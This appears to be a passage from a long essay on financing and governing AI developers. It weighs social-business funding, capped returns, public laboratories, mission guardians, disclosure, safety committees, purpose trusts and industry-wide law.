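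But Anthropic reached this point with investors' money, including $65 billion that it raised in May 2026. A social business would have to get there without such investors. OpenAI's plans suggest how far spending can exceed income even with a popular product. Its planned spending on computing grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The July presentation to investors projected that the company's spending would exceed its income by $278 billion. If ten-year loans without interest filled that gap, the lenders would in effect be giving away about $137 billion.

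### Could governments or philanthropists?

A rich government could afford to fund a leading AI developer as a social business. The Apollo program cost the United States around $300 billion in today's money, about the same as OpenAI's projected shortfall, and nobody expected a financial return. But under Yunus's model investors control the company, so a government that supplied most of the capital would also choose the directors unless the charter provided otherwise. Governments can put heavy pressure on a company even without a large stake, as Yunus found at Grameen Bank and Anthropic found with the Pentagon, and a government that was also the main lender could apply much more.

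Philanthropists have more money for this than they used to, largely because of AI itself. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which at the offer price comes to:

7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion

That is nearly as much as the company kept from its public offering. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth almost $200 billion in September. Together the two fortunes could finance a very large social business, but both consist of shares in AI companies, and neither would exist if OpenAI and Anthropic had been social businesses from the beginning. To turn the shares into cash, the owners would have to sell them to investors who expect a profit.

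### Could a lower cap on returns work?

OpenAI's old cap of 100 times the original investment was too high to affect investors much, but a far lower one could still attract capital. Suppose investors think there is a one-in-three chance of losing everything over ten years, and they want to earn 7 percent a year on average. They need an expected $197 for every $100 they invest, so the successful outcome has to pay:

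$197 ÷ ⅔ ≈ $295

A return capped at about three times their money would be enough to attract investors. Any profit above the cap could go to a charity or stay in the company. This structure would be much closer to Yunus's model than OpenAI's old one was, and it would not depend on investors' generosity.

A company that caps returns is harder to fund because investors can choose a competitor with no cap. OpenAI gave up its own cap in 2025, and even without one it can't always raise as much as it wants. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported that by early November OpenAI had raised little more than half of the $20 billion it was seeking. A company that capped returns at three times the investment would probably raise much less.

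### What nonprofit and public developers can afford

Some organizations build AI models without owing anyone a profit, but on far smaller budgets. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It trains a family of language models called OLMo and publishes the models with their training data and code, so that other researchers can see how they work. In August 2025 it won $152 million for a five-year project to build open models for science, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million in money and equipment from Nvidia. That is about $30 million a year, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

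In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and published the details of its training. Their program, the Swiss AI Initiative, has about 20 million Swiss francs of public funding and can use roughly 20 million hours of computing time a year on a state-owned supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that time would be worth about $50 million a year.

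Neither organization's models compete with the best commercial ones, and neither organization is a social business, since both depend on grants or public money. This kind of funding can still produce useful research and models that anyone can inspect. Foundation-owned companies have not caught up with the leading developers either. The Mozilla Foundation started an AI company, Mozilla.ai, with $30 million in 2023, but it mainly makes tools for using other developers' models.

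### Using AI instead of training it

Yunus's model is much more practical for a company that applies existing AI to a particular problem. Suppose a social business needs $5 million to build a telephone service that advises farmers in their own language. If it borrows the money for ten years without interest, its lenders in effect give it about $2.5 million, which one foundation could afford. The service could charge each farmer a small fee, and researchers could compare the harvests of farmers who use it with those of farmers who do not.

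The technology for this already exists. Stan (2026) reports in *World Bank backs 'small AI' for developing countries* that Paschal Donohoe of the World Bank thinks compact models running on phones in local languages could speed up growth in developing countries. Two nonprofits offer broadly similar services. Digital Green runs an AI adviser for farmers in India and several African countries, and Khan Academy has sold American families an AI tutor, built on OpenAI's models, for about $4 a month. Both still rely on donations, so Yunus would class them as charities for now.

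Grameen Danone found with its yogurt that people may not pay for something just because it is good for them. Farming advice has better prospects if it raises a family's income within one season. A company selling this advice would still depend on its AI model's supplier, which could raise the price or withdraw the model. Running an open model on its own computers would avoid this, though that model might be less capable.

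### Proposals to convert the companies

O'Neill and colleagues want to change the leading developers. They are "post-growth" researchers, who think rich countries should stop treating economic growth as a goal. They argue that AI companies are in an arms race for profit, data and market dominance, and that the leading labs could become not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and collective ownership. Because AI affects everyone, not only the companies' employees, they also see a strong case for nationalizing its development or handing it to an international laboratory like CERN, the European center for particle physics.

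Research cited in support of the proposal suggests that cooperatives and not-for-profit businesses are more likely to meet people's real needs. Such comparisons can suffer from the same selection problem as studies of benefit corporations. But the proposal would at least remove investors' claim on profit.

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, buying out every OpenAI stockholder except its foundation would cost more than $900 billion, or about a year and a half of all American charitable giving. The new owner would also have to cover the projected shortfall of $278 billion. The US government could take the company by law, but the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. Stockholders could in theory agree to give up their profits for nothing, but they have no reason to.

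A new public laboratory would avoid the cost of a buyout, but one on Anthropic's scale would be far larger than CERN. CERN runs on roughly $1.5 billion a year, shared among more than twenty countries, and Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months from September are about 47 times that. Governments could fund such a laboratory if they thought it important enough.

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, make a more modest proposal for "public AI" that is publicly funded and governed and open to everyone. It could be a national agency like a health service, a public option alongside commercial models, or a group of library-like organizations that help people use a variety of models. Some versions could run on existing private or open-source models, which would avoid most of the cost of training. Vincent and colleagues also expect officials who have built AI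 themselves to regulate it better. They acknowledge that a public service has to be competitive with private ones "or risk irrelevance", although it could still be useful for research and for setting standards.

A developer needs $100 billion to stay competitive mainly because others are spending as much. O'Neill and colleagues also propose limits on the energy that data centers use and on the computing power available for AI. If such limits applied to every developer, a not-for-profit laboratory could remain competitive with far less money, and a few governments or large foundations might be able to afford a loan to it on Yunus's terms. But no company can impose those limits through its own charter. They would require laws in every country with a leading developer, and the United States and China would both have to agree.

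## What would make a mission lock bind an AI company?

Even the AI developers with the strongest stated missions need investors who expect a profit. These developers rely on mission guardians, such as the directors of OpenAI's foundation and the trustees at Anthropic, who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of the mission. Legal scholars disagree about whether guardians are more likely to do too little or too much, and fixing one problem can worsen the other.

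### Too little or too much?

The usual prediction is that guardians will do too little to protect the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes this to the leverage of staff and suppliers who hold valuable stakes in the company. In 2023, when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft wanted Sam Altman to return, the board had no group with similar leverage on its side.

*Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (Tallarita 2024) argues that shielding a board from investors doesn't make it pursue the mission. A contract can forbid particular deals, such as licensing technology to a for-profit firm, but it can't specify whom to hire as chief executive, when to fire that person, or how to weigh safety against revenue in a case nobody foresaw. The directors have to make those decisions, and outsiders can't easily judge the directors' character in advance.

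In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) argue more harshly that companies like OpenAI, which mix profit with a public purpose, have the weaknesses of both businesses and charities and the strengths of neither. That goes too far on fundraising, since OpenAI has raised sums no charity could. Their complaint that nobody can hold such a company to its public commitments is harder to answer.

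Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but think they may also do too much. A company can't reward directors for benefiting humanity the way it can for raising profit, because nobody can measure the benefit. If investors can't remove the guardians either, neither pay nor fear of dismissal will deter them from a bad decision. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals". They think OpenAI's board in 2023, like Ben & Jerry's directors in 2021, caused "double trouble" by hurting both investors and its own cause. They would prefer to let stockholders override the guardians, and they predict that few companies will install guardians without such an override.

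Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and the motives in both are disputed. Fried and Reiter concede that Ben & Jerry's directors may have been pursuing personal politics, and that OpenAI's directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety: "perhaps they just did not like him." They reply that the damage was the same either way, and they doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused it. That is a fair warning to investors, but if OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for withholding information, as its statement implied, it acted as ordinary boards also do when they distrust a chief executive.

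It is also hard to show that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter point out that Altman stayed while safety-minded researchers such as Ilya Sutskever later left. But Altman would also have stayed if the board had done nothing, and people had left over safety concerns before, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left in 2020 to start Anthropic (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). The Ben & Jerry's case is stronger, because the directors tried to end certain sales and the seller gained permanent rights. Even so, public failures attract more attention than quiet successes, such as the factory that the Ben & Jerry's directors say they saved in 2008.

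The OpenAI case supports both sides. The board acted more boldly than its investors wanted, then lost because the staff and a supplier had more power. If investors had also been able to dismiss the directors, the board would have been weaker still. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. It also makes them answer to investors, while most other proposals try to make them answer to someone who cares about the mission.

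### Goals that an outsider can check

A purpose as broad as benefiting humanity can justify almost any decision. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025) calls for state laws that require public benefit corporations (PBCs) to adopt specific, measurable goals with deadlines and to tie bonuses and promotions to those goals. Companies would also have to publish detailed annual reports and have independent experts audit them.

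A measurable promise could work well for Tarn Filters. The company could pledge that in a random sample of 400 homes, at least 95 percent of its filters would still block arsenic after twelve months. A university could test the filters and publish the results.

An AI developer can't report how many catastrophes it has prevented. Some of the goals Marquis suggests, such as less biased answers and a smaller carbon footprint, are measurable but reveal little about the risk of a severe accident. A developer could more usefully commit to specific practices, such as giving outside testers a month with every model before release. An auditor could easily check that, although a company could keep the promise and still ignore what the testers found.

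Auditors can expose a broken promise, but a stockholder, court or public official has to act on it. The audits would cost money, and detailed test results could help competitors or criminals. A company could also set itself easy goals, or avoid its commitments by dropping its PBC status. In a July 2025 article, Marquis treated xAI as a PBC that was failing its mission, not knowing that xAI had quietly given up its benefit status fourteen months earlier.

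Marquis also proposes a chief ethics officer with the authority to halt products. Such an officer could act much faster than a court, but would need protection from being fired by the chief executive whose product they wanted to halt.

### Who could go to court?

Tallarita thinks a commitment is credible only if outsiders have both the power to enforce it and a strong incentive to do so. Those who can enforce Anthropic's trust have little incentive to do it. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and certain long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would presumably not sue trustees who allow a dangerous but profitable strategy.

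Marquis calls stockholder lawsuits a "hollow remedy" because most of the people AI might harm own no stock. Anthropic's listing created a partial way around this. Stockholders with $2 million in shares, about 24,100 at the offer price of $83, can sue over how the directors balance profit with the mission. A charity with $2 million to invest could buy the shares, bring a case and still own them afterward.

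A lawsuit against the directors would probably lose, because Delaware law protects almost any informed decision they make without a conflict of interest. Letting AI users or Tarn's well-owners sue would therefore achieve little unless legislators also told judges to examine these decisions more closely. Judges would then have to rule on technical questions they may not understand, and competitors might sue just to slow a company down. Directors could defend themselves by recording a long discussion of the public interest before doing what they had already planned.

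Attorneys general don't need to buy shares to enforce a company's mission, and two of them already oversee OpenAI's foundation. They lack the same authority over Anthropic because it has no charity above it. Delaware could extend its attorney general's powers to cover the stated purpose of every public benefit corporation.

Tallarita warns that attorney general offices are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, let alone large companies. More staff would cost taxpayers money unless the companies paid. A company could also withhold information or wait for a friendlier official to take office. Fried told Gioino it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure kept it from going public at a reasonable valuation.

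### A safety committee required by law

Guardians also need to understand what they are overseeing. Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors with expertise in the subject. The committee would recommend safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. Anthropic's safety and risk committee, which consists of two directors who do not specialize in AI, would not meet this standard.

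The model for a safety committee is the audit committee, which every company listed on a major US exchange must have. Audit committees oversee a company's accounts and receive employees' complaints about accounting. A safety committee with a similar duty could give worried researchers a way to report problems without going through management. But financial auditors apply detailed standards that their profession has developed over decades, and AI safety has no standards as settled.

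Stockholders would presumably enforce the rule in court, as they do other requirements of corporate law. Fan and Nguyen admit that the rule would be costly for start-ups that need all their money to build models, but they consider the danger serious enough to justify the cost. Qualified people without ties to any developer may also be scarce.

A company could avoid the requirement by incorporating in a state without one, since US courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs. It could also appoint experts unlikely to object. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates, but that group represents the investors whom the committee might have to disappoint. The committee they describe would mainly advise the board, so it would be weaker than the OpenAI committee that can halt a release.

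### Publishing the trust agreement

In 2023 Anthropic's legal advisers described its trust as "a kind of modest experiment" in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Outsiders can't learn much from the experiment without reading its terms. In 2024 Tallarita asked AI developers to disclose as much as listed companies do, including their charters, bylaws and major contracts. Anthropic has since disclosed a great deal to list its shares.

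Even one unpublished document can keep outsiders from knowing who controls a company. Fried and Reiter found an example in the charter Anthropic used before its listing. Certain board decisions could require approval from either a director elected by investors or 61 percent of all directors, and the trust's four of the seven seats came to only 57 percent. A separate, unpublished agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the trust's majority could decide on its own.

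Publishing the agreements that affect who chooses or removes a company's directors would cost very little. Securities regulators could punish a listed company for leaving out or misstating important terms, but requiring private companies to publish would take a new law or a condition set by an attorney general. The rule would have to cover every such agreement, or a company could move the important clauses into a document the rule did not mention. Publication would not restrain anyone by itself, but it would show the guardians' critics which promises they could try to enforce.

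### Paying people to protect the mission

None of these reforms changes the incentives of staff who own stock. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests making the number of shares employees receive after three years depend on the company's safety record. The chapter describes an outside body such as Anthropic's trust as a more trustworthy judge of that record than a board, which might itself drift from the mission. Employees could still profit from their work if it caused harm only after the three years ended.

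The chapter also discusses "flexible low yield paper", a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Suppose Tarn borrows $20 million at 3 percent instead of 8 percent, saving $1 million a year in interest. If Tarn later gives up affordable filters, the debt becomes two million new shares, and the holders of the original one million own only a third of the company. The owners would have a financial reason to keep the promise. If the shares were worth more than the debt, the lenders would also have one to watch for a breach, which is the kind of incentive Tallarita wants.

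The loan agreement would have to define abandonment precisely, and Tarn could raise its prices in steps too small to count as abandonment. A leading AI developer would also struggle to find enough lenders, since, according to the chapter, only some wealthy investors will accept a low return for a social purpose.

### Guardians chosen by the public

Trustees who appoint their own successors may come to share the views of a small circle. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes a purpose trust that would hold a golden share able to outvote all other shares. A representative group of people chosen by lot from the public would govern the trust, or people with a stake in the company could elect its governors. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* describes a milder version, in which an outside organization's golden share serves as an emergency brake for specified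 violations of the mission. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) goes further and proposes using purpose trusts to put AI under social ownership.

A binding vote matters because companies can ignore advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for an AI model, then trained a model on the resulting principles. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the experiment showed public input could work, but that Anthropic's product team ignored it.

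Choosing governors by lot would prevent insiders from picking their friends. But the governors would still answer to nobody, which is Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians. Elections would make governors answer to voters, but would also invite organized campaigns by employees, activists or competitors. Someone would also have to decide who could vote, which is difficult for a product that affects nearly everyone.

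The governors could enforce the mission themselves by voting the share. They would need pay, training and independent advisers, because a company that controlled their information could steer their decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that investors are still wary of purpose trusts and that it may be too late for a company to adopt one once it has powerful stockholders. Anthropic's founders would have to give up much of their control, and OpenAI's foundation would have to share its control.

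### Rules for every developer

Even a perfect lock binds only one company. Suppose Tarn's guardians delay the filter that leaked arsenic in a few tests, and a rival without guardians sells a similar one immediately. Tarn loses its $3 million a year, and the rival's filter exposes families to arsenic. A law requiring every filter to block arsenic for twelve months would protect families and remove the rival's advantage.

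Fried and Reiter apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that unless most developers have guardians, those without them will "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that the guarded ones give up. Voluntary adoption looks unlikely. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, both founded AI companies after leaving, and Gioino reports that neither used guardians. Staff and investors who doubt the dangers can also move to a less cautious company that pays better. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore concludes that people who take the risks seriously should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Anthropic made a similar point about careless competitors when it dropped its promise to pause.

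This is a strong reason not to treat company structure as a substitute for law. But laws have gaps too. The European Union passed a broad AI Act in 2024, while Fan and Nguyen expected the US Congress to rely mostly on existing laws. Regulators also depend on developers for information about new models, and may get it only after the important decisions have been made.

A developer can act earlier than an outside regulator. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because criminals could have used it to attack essential computer systems. It gave access to a few organizations that run such systems and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their defenses, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. Anthropic's staff knew what the model could do before any regulator could have tested it.

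Just Security finds Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos more alarming than reassuring, because the government had to rely on the company's goodwill. Another developer with the same model could have sold it to anyone, and unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway. The decision is also weak evidence for mission locks, since Just Security attributes it to Anthropic's own choice, not to a rule or trust that forced it.

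Internal checks may still help lawmakers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that companies can try out new forms of oversight faster than governments, which could later adopt the ones that work. Goldblatt, in a summary posted on LexBlog, doubts that any structure can prevent failure, especially when commercial pressure builds slowly and never triggers a formal review. But a structure can make failure visible and attach consequences to it, which gives regulators something to act on.

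Legislators could also combine the two approaches, as Fan and Nguyen's proposal partly does. A law could require every developer of the most capable models to have an independent safety committee that sees test results before a release, can delay it, and must tell a regulator when management disagrees with the committee. The regulator would learn of problems earlier, and a cautious company would no longer be the only one waiting. Developers in other countries could still go ahead unless their governments adopted similar rules.
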